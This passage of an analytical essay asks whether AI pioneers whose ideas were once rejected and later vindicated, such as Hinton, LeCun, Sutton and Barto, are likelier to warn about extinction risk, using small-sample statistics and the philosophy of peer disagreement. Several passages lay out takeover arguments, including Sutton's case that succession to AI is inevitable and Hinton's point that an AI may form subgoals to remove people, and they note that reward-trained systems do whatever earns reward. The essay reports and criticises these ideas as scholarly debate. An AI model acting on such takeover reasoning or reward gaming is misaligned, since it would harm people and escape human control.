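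The two men then took different sides on AI risk. Barto signed the 2023 extinction statement. Sutton said in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* that the concerns are overblown and that he is disappointed in fellow researchers for helping to demonise their field. Six months later, he told a Shanghai conference that people and organisations who benefit from the fear are stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

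Barto's position is milder than his signature suggests. Axios reported in March 2025 that both he and Sutton thought current fears overblown, while the Associated Press reported the same day that Barto disagreed with Sutton about this. The Associated Press account is more convincing because it reports Barto's direct reply to Sutton that people must be aware of "potential unexpected consequences". In Axios's only quotation from him on the subject, Barto is hopeful and assumes "sufficient caution". heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* describes him as worried about companies releasing products without enough testing, not about a doomsday scenario.

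His own technology gives him a reason for caution, although Sutton knows its mathematics at least as well. A system that learns from rewards will learn to do whatever earns them, including things its makers never thought of. Brodsky's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future* quotes him calling it "a non-trivial problem" to make AI act on human values and admitting that he has no prescription for it.

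This pair is a better natural comparison than the three laureates. Barto taught Sutton, they wrote the standard textbook together, the field ignored the same work by both, and the same success proved them right. None of that can explain why they disagree. Their remaining differences are mostly personal. Barto retired in 2012 and calls himself a Luddite, while Sutton is still trying to build a mind. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company in July to develop an AI that learns continually on about 20 watts of power. His new venture gives him a financial reason to play down the danger, but he was doing so before he founded it.

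### "Content being out of sync"

Sutton has explained more plainly than any of the three laureates how earlier success makes it easier for him to disagree now, which is the mechanism that the independence version of the hypothesis requires. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described himself as "content being out of sync with my field", perhaps for decades, because he had occasionally been proved right before.

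Sutton's remark was about how to build AI, however, and he did not extend it to existential risk. He thinks machines should learn from their own experience and not from human text, and he doubts that language models will lead to full intelligence. If his confidence does carry over to risk, it helps him reject the warnings, so his case supports the independence version and counts against the alarm version.

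Sutton has also given a different account of himself. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the new company, he recalls going to the University of Alberta in 2003, during a slump in AI, when he was seriously ill with cancer and expected to die. Asked why he kept working on an unpopular subject, he says it was probably habit, or perhaps vanity, and that being determined has always come easily to him. That sounds like a lifelong trait. He doesn't accept that he is a contrarian, because he thinks he agrees with what most thinkers about the mind have always believed and that today's AI researchers are the strange ones.

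### People who expect to lose control and don't mind

LeCun is calm because he expects people to stay in charge of intelligent machines, whereas Sutton expects the machines to take over. Sutton told Patel that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so there is no agreed view on how to run the world. He said researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. From this he concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced people, is inevitable.

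Stuart Russell, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, starts from almost the same premise as Sutton. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, from November 2026, Russell asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and says it is extraordinarily difficult to find a good answer. Unlike Sutton, who sees this as a reason to be proud of AI as our offspring, Russell sees it as a reason to keep such systems off the market until their makers can show they are safe.

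Sutton's argument has gaps. Countries have agreed on common rules without a world government, such as the ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so the lack of a single authority doesn't make a takeover inevitable. The last step also assumes that intelligent machines will have goals that resources help them achieve, but Bengio is trying to build one with no goals. Patel accepted all four steps but objected to Sutton's cheerfulness. He said a successor could be admirable or monstrous, and that we would hardly hand power to a future generation we expected to be Nazis. Sutton replied that people have little control over the distant future anyway and that the present is "pretty bad". He agreed that change should be voluntary, but most people have not agreed to this change, and his argument implies that it will happen whether or not they do.

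This complicates the third question. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, so by the literal definition Sutton puts the risk near 100%. He counts as dismissing it because he doesn't consider that outcome a catastrophe. His timeline doesn't separate him from the people who are alarmed, either. He told BetaKit there was a one-in-four chance of human-like AI by 2030 and even odds by 2040, which is not far from Bengio's range. Technical beliefs may explain why LeCun disagrees with Hinton, but Sutton's disagreement with Russell is largely about values.

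Jürgen Schmidhuber takes a similar view. He worked on neural networks in Switzerland while they were out of favour, and in 1997 he and his student Sepp Hochreiter published the design of the long short-term memory, a network that can retain information over long sequences. By the mid-2010s phone makers and search companies were using it for speech and translation. In remarks collected by organism.earth, he predicts that AIs will spread through the solar system and then the galaxy, and that in the long run humans won't be able to follow.

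Schmidhuber isn't afraid of superintelligent machines because he thinks they will be interested mainly in one another. In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, he said that people are cleverer than ants but don't set out to kill them. Metacast's podcast listing *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* summarises a later version of his argument, in which AIs that do science will be so curious about their origins that they will want to protect life.

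The ant comparison is less reassuring than Schmidhuber intends. People rarely hate ants, but they pour concrete over ant nests without thinking about it. Hinton's current argument is about this kind of indifference. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people. Schmidhuber's hope that the machines will be curious about us is a better answer, since people do protect animals they find interesting, but he is guessing what the machines will want.

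His disagreement with the laureates may also be partly personal. He has accused them for years of taking credit for work that he and others did first, so he probably wouldn't defer to Hinton on any subject.

### Hopfield, Sejnowski and Pearl

John Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton. In 1982 he described a network that can recall a whole stored pattern from a fragment of it, and his paper helped bring neural networks back into fashion. He was less of an outsider than the other researchers discussed here. Neural networks were unpopular in AI, but Hopfield was an eminent physicist, and physicists did not shun him for his interest in them.

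Hopfield's position on risk is clearer. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (careersettler, 2023) reproduces the names on the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and his is fourteenth. Signing meets the rule because the letter asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. A few names on the early list turned out to be false, but Hopfield's later remarks are consistent with the letter. After winning the Nobel Prize, he told reporters that, as a physicist, he was unnerved by a technology nobody understood well enough to control.

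Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton in the 1980s and kept working on neural networks, which would place him among the outsiders who were proved right. But his view on the risk of extinction from AI is unclear, and his friendship with Hinton is not evidence that he shares Hinton's opinions.

Judea Pearl developed methods for reasoning with probabilities when most AI researchers preferred fixed rules. He then spent decades persuading statisticians to accept a mathematics of cause and effect. He won the 2011 Turing Award, though no single event vindicated him as ImageNet vindicated the laureates. In 2018 he said that AI researchers were breeding a new species that would eventually act for itself, and he urged caution, but this was not a warning about extinction.

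In November 2026 Pearl also signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Since people with opposite views on extinction could sign the statement, Pearl's signature doesn't show that he is alarmed, and his position is unclear too.

### Insiders who gave the warning first

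Russell has never been an outsider in AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook, which covers every major approach and doesn't depend on any one of them succeeding. Gilman says in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that Russell has been warning about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone in the field. Russell's book on losing control of AI came out in 2019, when Hinton and Bengio still thought the danger was remote.

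He has not softened his position since. In NDTV's September 2026 article *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares a mere slowdown to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants companies to have to show that their systems are safe before they can proceed, as aircraft makers must.

People can reach these conclusions without a history of rejection. That doesn't refute the alarm version, which concerns only what makes a warning more likely, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked doesn't refute the claim that smoking raises the risk. But these cases do raise the rate of warning among insiders, and the rate among vindicated outsiders must be higher still if the hypothesis is right.

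Norvig, who was a research director at Google for many years, also signed the 2023 statement. He speaks publicly about AI risk much less insistently than Russell does, so his signature is the main evidence of his view.

Michael Jordan of Berkeley also became an insider. In 1986 he designed an early neural network with a kind of memory, but he soon moved to the statistical methods that dominated machine learning in the 1990s and became one of their leading figures. He has long complained that people exaggerate how close machines are to human intelligence. That complaint doesn't address what would happen if machines reached it, so his view of extinction is unclear.

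Gary Marcus belongs with neither group. For more than twenty years he has argued that neural networks need help from the explicit symbols of the older approach, and the 2012 result looked like a defeat for him. He thinks later events have borne him out, but most of the field hasn't conceded this. He signed the pause letter, but has also said that he isn't very worried about extinction itself. He quarrels with Hinton about what language models understand and with LeCun about who criticised them first, so a researcher can dissent strongly without first being vindicated.

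### Counting the cases

The table gives the answers for all thirteen.

| Researcher | Field rejected the approach for ten years? | Later proved right? | On existential risk | Does a close peer disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Yes | Warns | Yes (LeCun) |
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Warns | Yes (LeCun) |
| LeCun | Yes | Yes | Dismisses | Yes (Hinton, Bengio) |
| Barto | Yes | Yes | Warns | Yes (Sutton) |
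| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Dismisses | Yes (Barto) |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes | Dismisses | Unclear |
| Hopfield | Yes, in AI | Yes | Warns | No (Hinton agrees) |
| Sejnowski | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pearl | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russell | No | Does not apply | Warns | No (Norvig agrees) |
| Norvig | No | Does not apply | Warns | No (Russell agrees) |
| Jordan | No | Does not apply | Unclear | Unclear |
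| Marcus | Yes | Disputed | Mixed | Unclear |

If we leave out Marcus and everyone whose view is unclear, four of the seven vindicated outsiders (57%) and both insiders warn about existential risk. The alarm version predicts a higher rate among the outsiders.

Fisher's exact test shows how seriously to take such a difference. It suits small tables because it works by counting every possible arrangement. Nine people have a clear view, of whom six warn and three dismiss. If a history of rejection makes no difference, the two insiders are like two names drawn from a hat containing all nine. The probability that *k* of those two warn is

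[C(6, *k*) × C(3, 2 − *k*)] / C(9, 2)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. There are 36 possible pairs. In 15 of them both people warn, in 18 only one does, and in 3 neither does. The actual result, with both warning, therefore had a probability of 15/36, or 42%. The usual version of the test adds every outcome that is no more likely than the one observed, which here means the 3 pairs in which neither warns. That gives 18/36, so chance alone would produce a result at least this unusual half the time.

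With only six warnings and three dismissals, the alarm version could not have met the 5% threshold that scientists usually require. The strongest possible result in its favor, both insiders dismissing the danger, would occur by chance with a probability of 3/36, or 8%.

The test also rules out very little. Let *ψ* be the odds that an outsider warns divided by the odds that an insider does, so that *ψ* = 1 means no difference. The chance that both insiders would warn is then

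5 / [(1 + *ψ*)(5 + *ψ*)]

This stays above 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% range, until *ψ* reaches about 11. Odds eleven times higher would mean that if 20% of insiders warned, about 73% of outsiders would. The nine cases are compatible with an effect that large, and also with exclusion making people much less likely to warn.

Changing the doubtful answers doesn't strengthen the alarm version. Sejnowski, Pearl and Jordan can be assigned to the two sides in eight ways, and the test gives results from 0.20 to 1. Outsiders don't warn at a higher rate than insiders in any of the eight assignments. The test gives 0.44 if Barto is counted as dismissing the danger, as Axios portrays him, and 0.46 if Hopfield is counted as an insider.

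A study would need roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% in one group and 40% in the other. There may not be 100 eminent AI researchers who spent a decade working on unpopular ideas and were then proved right, so a proper study would have to include less famous ones.

### Whether the outsiders quarrel more

The four-to-three split among the seven outsiders can't show the unusually wide disagreement that the independence version predicts, because surveys find AI researchers at large fairly evenly divided too. The variance of a yes-or-no opinion is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes, and it can never exceed 0.25. For the outsiders it is 0.245, which can't be much higher than the variance among researchers at large.

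In the last column of the table, five of the six outsiders with a clear answer have a close peer on the other side, and neither of the two insiders does. If the five yeses and three noes were assigned at random among the eight people, the chance that both insiders would be noes is 3/28, or 11%. This is the nearest the table comes to supporting the hypothesis.

Fisher's test treats each person as a separate case, but the five people counted as a yes come from only two disputes, one among the three laureates and one between Sutton and Barto. Every dispute makes at least two people look independent-minded. If we count collaborations instead of people, two split over AI risk and one, between Russell and Norvig, did not. Three collaborations are too few to draw a conclusion from.

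David Silver, Sutton's former student and the leading scientist behind AlphaGo, signed the extinction statement, so Sutton disagrees about AI risk with both his teacher and one of his most successful students. He seems to find this no harder than rejecting language models.

### Researchers whom nobody interviews

All thirteen people are famous, and fame depends partly on what a person says. A retired pioneer who warns that AI could end humanity will get a call from a journalist, while one who thinks everything will be fine may not. If people who warn come to public notice at a rate *f*_w, and people who don't at a rate *f*_d, then

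odds of warning in the sample = odds in the whole group × (*f*_w / *f*_d)

Suppose only 30% of vindicated outsiders warn about AI, but those who do are three times as likely to attract attention. The odds that an outsider warns rise from 3/7 in the whole group to 9/7 among the visible ones, so 56% of visible outsiders will be warning about AI, almost exactly the share in the table.

Looking for more examples among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* would make the selection bias worse, because everyone on the list chose to sign. The longer list includes Paul Rosenbloom, who helped build Soar, one of the most ambitious programs of symbolic AI, the approach that lost out to Hinton's neural networks. His signature doesn't prove that people will speak out without having been vindicated, because the list doesn't show how many of his old colleagues were asked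 and refused.

The most serious gap is among people whose unpopular ideas never succeeded. To isolate the effect of being proved right, one has to compare people who all went through rejection:

effect of vindication = share of vindicated outsiders who warn − share of unvindicated outsiders who warn

The table gives a poor estimate of the first share and almost no information about the second, since Marcus is the only candidate and his answer is mixed. Comparing Hinton with Russell can't make up for this, because they differ both in whether their ideas were rejected and in whether they were later proved right.

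People who gave up on neural networks in the 1990s would be especially informative. Most of them went into other kinds of computing or left research, and unlike Jordan they did not become eminent. The ImageNet result showed that they had been right at first and that the colleagues who talked them out of neural networks were wrong. They had the same reason as Hinton to distrust the next consensus, but they had been less stubborn and won no prizes. If they now contradict their colleagues about AI as readily as the laureates do, then dissent requires neither a stubborn character nor a Turing Award, and seeing a consensus proved wrong becomes a much more plausible cause.

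## How much weight a vindicated dissenter's next dissent deserves

Admirers of Hinton argue that people should listen to him because he was right about neural networks when almost everyone in AI disagreed. LeCun's admirers say the same about LeCun. The argument can't settle the dispute between the two men, as one can see by writing it in terms of odds:

odds that Hinton is right and not LeCun = odds on all other evidence × (weight of Hinton's record / weight of LeCun's record)

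If the two men's records deserve equal weight, the last term is one, and their past success doesn't affect the comparison between them. It might still be a reason to trust either man more than a researcher without such a record. How strong a reason depends on how often people who were right when their field disagreed are right the next time they dissent.

### What one success is worth

Suppose 1,000 contrarians each reject the common view in their field. A hundred of them have good judgement and are right 30% of the time. The other 900 are right 5% of the time. Before the results are in, any one of these dissents has a 7.5% chance of being right.

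Thirty of the good judges and 45 of the others then turn out to be right. Good judges made up 10% of the original group but make up 40% of these 75 winners. The chance that a winner's next dissent is right is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

One success has doubled the chance that the dissenter's next dissent is right, but only to 15%. A second success would raise it to 25%, and no number of successes could raise it above 30%, because nobody in the example is right more often than that. These rates are invented, but Hinton also says in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that most dissenting ideas are wrong.

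The example assumes that everyone dissents equally often. If each of the 900 poor judges tries ten times and each good judge tries once, about 40% of the poor judges will be right at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), compared with 30% of the good ones. Having been right at least once is then slight evidence of poor judgement, and the chance that such a person's next dissent is right falls to 6.9%. Assessing a dissenter therefore requires counting failures as well as successes. Hinton's failures include capsule networks and his early preference for Boltzmann machines over backpropagation.

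### Economists who foresaw the unexpected

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found a pattern of this kind among professional forecasters. They used a Wall Street Journal survey that asks economists every six months to predict figures such as inflation. As Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?*, they took the predictions of roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average forecast. They then compared each economist's success at predicting extreme outcomes with their overall accuracy.

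The economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. One analyst correctly predicted six of these outcomes, more than anyone else, but had the worst record in the survey. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, says that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5%, against an average of 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn ranked first after predicting high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He had visited a clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and decided that people must have money to spend. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

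Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right.

A small model shows how strong this effect can be. In it, the quantity to be forecast follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each forecaster sees its true value plus random noise with the same spread. Half of the variation in the figure a forecaster sees is noise, so the most accurate forecast is half that figure. A careful forecaster reports half the figure, and a hasty one reports all of it. The hasty forecaster's average squared error is 1, twice the careful one's. But he correctly predicts values above 2 about ten times as often, because the careful forecaster predicts one only when he sees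 a figure above 4. When the hasty forecaster predicts such a value, he is right 18% of the time, compared with 61% for the careful one.

Keohane's main example is Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession. His peers thought he was a crank at the time. After the crisis made him famous, he predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. Oil ended the year just under $80 and the index above 1,115.

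The study covers only three years, and forecasting inflation differs from pursuing a research programme. Sohn had a story about jeans to support his forecast, whereas the neural network researchers had decades to test their idea, and LeCun's networks were reading cheques long before most of the field accepted it. Denrell himself says that nobody wins an Olympic sprint by luck, but unskilled people do sometimes get rich by trading. Building a network that beats every rival on the same test pictures is more like winning a sprint, while predicting what AI will do to humanity is more like trading.

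Denrell's later work also gives the laureates' admirers an argument. In *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) show that success after an early failure can be especially impressive if failure holds back weak people more than strong ones. They found effects consistent with this among Canadian hockey players and in an experimental music market. For example, suppose that early rejection cuts a strong researcher's chance of eventual success from 50% to 40%, and a weak researcher's from 30% to 5%. The strong researcher is then eight times as likely to succeed as the weak one, compared with 1.7 times without the rejection. If years of refused papers affected neural network researchers this way, those who later succeeded were probably very good at research.

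They may still have been right partly for the wrong reasons. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that the brain inspired the three men to choose neural networks, but that the networks probably work because they can represent information in a very large number of dimensions. Backpropagation has little in common with how brains learn. A commenter replies that the pioneers copied the brain because it was so capable, and got capable machines as a result. That seems a fair defence of their choice, but it gives less support to any detailed theory they held about why neural networks would work.

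### When equals disagree

Philosophers study a more general version of this problem. If two equally able people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, how much should each change their view when they learn that they disagree?

Adam Elga and David Christensen defend the equal-weight view, on which equally reliable people who disagree should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) gives the example of two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who each calculate the share per person of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen says the first friend should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. The friends should average their confidence in each answer, not the answers themselves, so neither has any reason to believe $44.

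The view includes a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Independence. You may discount your friend's answer because she has been drinking or because you checked yours twice, but not merely because she disagrees with you. Otherwise you could treat every disagreement as evidence that the other person was wrong, and after enough of them conclude that you were the better judge without having checked any of the answers.

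The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal-weight view is false. He doubts that a body of evidence always permits only one exact degree of confidence. If it allows a range, two people can differ within that range without either having made a mistake. He also gives a case in which the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but two people misread it, and one is 70% confident and the other 90%. Under the equal-weight view, they should settle on 80%, even though the evidence they share suggests the claim is probably false. Kelly thinks people should instead consider both each other's opinions and the original evidence, so someone who has read the evidence correctly may move less than halfway toward the other's view.

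Defenders of equal weight reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician can reasonably trust a flawed proof after an able colleague has checked it. Kelly's position is also hard to apply in practice, because each side in a dispute usually believes that it, and not the other, has read the evidence correctly.

### Hinton and LeCun in November 2023

The laureates had a short version of this argument in public. In the autumn of 2023, according to VentureBeat, LeCun wrote that some technology leaders were sincerely worried about existential risk but had an "unwarranted superiority complex", believing it was fine for them to build powerful AI but not for everyone else. Hinton then made a similar charge against LeCun. In a post reproduced in Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, he wrote that anyone who thinks the risk of an AI takeover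 is tiny must be giving a tiny weight to the opinions of many equally qualified experts. LeCun answered that he just thought Hinton and those experts were making wrong assumptions.

Hinton was in effect applying the equal-weight view. LeCun's reply breaks the Independence rule because it discounts his peers for holding the assumptions in dispute. Kelly would allow it if LeCun had judged the evidence better. But others can't tell whether he had from a one-sentence reply, so they have to look at his technical case against language models and for guardrails.

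The charge is awkward for Hinton to make, because for decades he gave little weight to equally qualified experts' views on neural networks. The equal-weight view would have allowed him to work on neural networks anyway, since it concerns how confident a person should be, not what they should work on. A graduate student in 1973 could have given them a 20% chance of success and still spent a career on them, because the potential benefit was large and most people were working on something else. But by his own account, Hinton was far more confident than that.

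Splitting the difference would also help Hinton's case more than LeCun's. Take Hinton's estimate of the risk as 15% and suppose that LeCun's is 0.01%. A plain average is 7.5%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives

√[(0.15/0.85) × (0.0001/0.9999)] ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. The two methods disagree by a factor of almost twenty, so "split the difference" isn't a precise instruction. Yet few people would board a bus with even a 0.4% chance of crashing, and LeCun would have to move from no worry at all to a good deal of it. A sceptic can fairly object that plain averaging favours whoever names the biggest number. That is why the view applies only to people whose competence was established before the argument began.

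The equally qualified experts also include many more than three people. The 1,321 researchers who answered the first extinction question in the 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2%. Giving Hinton's 15% and LeCun's near-zero figure the weight of 100 researchers each, a very generous allowance for having been right in 2012, would lower that average only to 15.1%.

Bengio had proposed a third approach that summer. His call to combine all the views that fit facts and logic, which he described as Bayesian, amounts to

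P(catastrophe) = Σ P(*M*ᵢ | data) × P(catastrophe | *M*ᵢ)

where each *M*ᵢ is a different account of how AI will develop. An account loses weight when it fits the data badly, whoever proposed it. This differs from equal weight, which counts people, and it leaves room for LeCun's complaint about assumptions if he can show that they conflict with the evidence. Bengio compares the dispute to machine learning, where models that fit the same data can disagree strongly about cases the data don't cover. For such cases the formula can't choose between the models, and the answer depends on how plausible each seemed at the start.

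Bengio also separates what scientists should claim from what decision-makers should do. He recalls that before the first nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a 10% possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. They could disagree about what caution required even if they agreed on the probability.

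Good evidence supports combining opinions in general. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, 208 academic experts forecast the outcomes of 15 versions of an online experiment. Their average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging works because people's separate errors partly cancel, but it doesn't correct errors they share, such as the one made by the AI researchers who dismissed neural networks.

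### Later forecasts by the three

A track record can include more than being right about neural networks in 2012. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the first arguments about AI risk. It weighs a series of his dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions against the credit he deserves for thinking about the subject so early, and concludes that the predictions at least cancel out that credit.

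Hinton made his best-known later forecast in 2016, when he told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

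Hinton did better on the technology. Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits him with foreseeing that AI would match or exceed physicians' performance, which it now does. His mistake was to infer from this how many radiologists hospitals would need, which depends on the number of scans as well as the time each one takes. If AI cut the time per scan by 30% while an ageing population and cheaper readings raised the number of scans by 50%, hospitals would need 5% more radiologists (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). Hinton now says he was right about the direction but that AI is making radiologists more efficient instead of replacing them, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton’s wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

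Hinton's confident claim about someone else's profession should not count as a failed dissent from his AI colleagues. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that Bengio and Sutton were on stage with Hinton and that neither objected. The video shows Sutton nodding. All three had been right about an unpopular approach to AI, and none of them publicly questioned the claim.

LeCun's forecasts are harder to score. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, from 2023, he was already explaining why he didn't expect language models to scale up to general intelligence. TechSpot reports that he later told the Wall Street Journal they weren't as smart as a house cat. Language models now write long computer programs, but he could reply that he meant a cat's understanding of the physical world. A forecast with no date and no agreed test can neither damage nor improve anyone's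 record. His prediction in October 2025 that nobody sensible would be using today's kind of model within three to five years is much better, because it will be plainly right or wrong by late 2030.

He and Hinton do share one later success. In 2022 both rejected the claim by Gary Marcus and other critics that deep learning had hit a wall, and the language models of the next few years showed that it hadn't. But rejecting that claim was hardly unpopular by 2022.

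Bengio's record on timing is poor, as he admits, since he had to abandon his old timetable after ChatGPT appeared. His revised estimate in 2023 was 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. In December 2024 Hinton gave a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in 4 to 19 years, which covers almost the same dates. He said he had subtracted a year from his guess a year earlier of 5 to 20 years. Neither range has begun, so neither forecast can add to its author's authority yet.

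### From learning algorithms to society

The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five things a novice can consider when judging experts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record. The appeal to 2012 uses only the track record, and that record has to be in the right subject. Kelly notes that such records are much easier to find for weather forecasts than for questions in metaphysics. For now, they are also hard to find for forecasts of what superhuman AI would do.

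A past success can lose nearly all its value as evidence when the next dissent is on a different subject. In the example of the 1,000 contrarians, one success raised the chance that the next dissent was right from 7.5% to 15%, but only because both dissents drew on the same skill. Suppose instead that the first concerned learning algorithms and the second concerns society. Suppose also that 10% of the contrarians again have good judgement about society, rising to 20% among those who are good judges of algorithms. A success with algorithms then raises the chance of good judgement about society only from 10% to about 13%, and the chance that the next dissent is right only from 7.5% to 8.3%.

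Nobody has measured how closely skill at judging a technology is related to skill at predicting its effects. In radiology, for example, Hinton judged the technology well and its effects badly. Philip Tetlock's study of more than 80,000 political predictions gives a broader reason for doubt. Keohane reports that the experts did about as well as chance and that those most in demand made bolder and less accurate forecasts. Those forecasts were about politics, though, and researchers who understand neural networks surely know more than political commentators about what the networks might do.

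The risk of extinction from AI involves both kinds of judgement. The three men have spent their lives on work close to the question of whether a capable network would develop goals of its own, so their opinions on it deserve more weight than most people's. Whether companies would release such a system anyway, and whether governments would stop them, are questions about institutions. Hinton's alarm depends on pessimistic answers to those questions. LeCun's calm also depends on a forecast about institutions, because guardrails protect people only if every company that builds a powerful system installs and maintains them.
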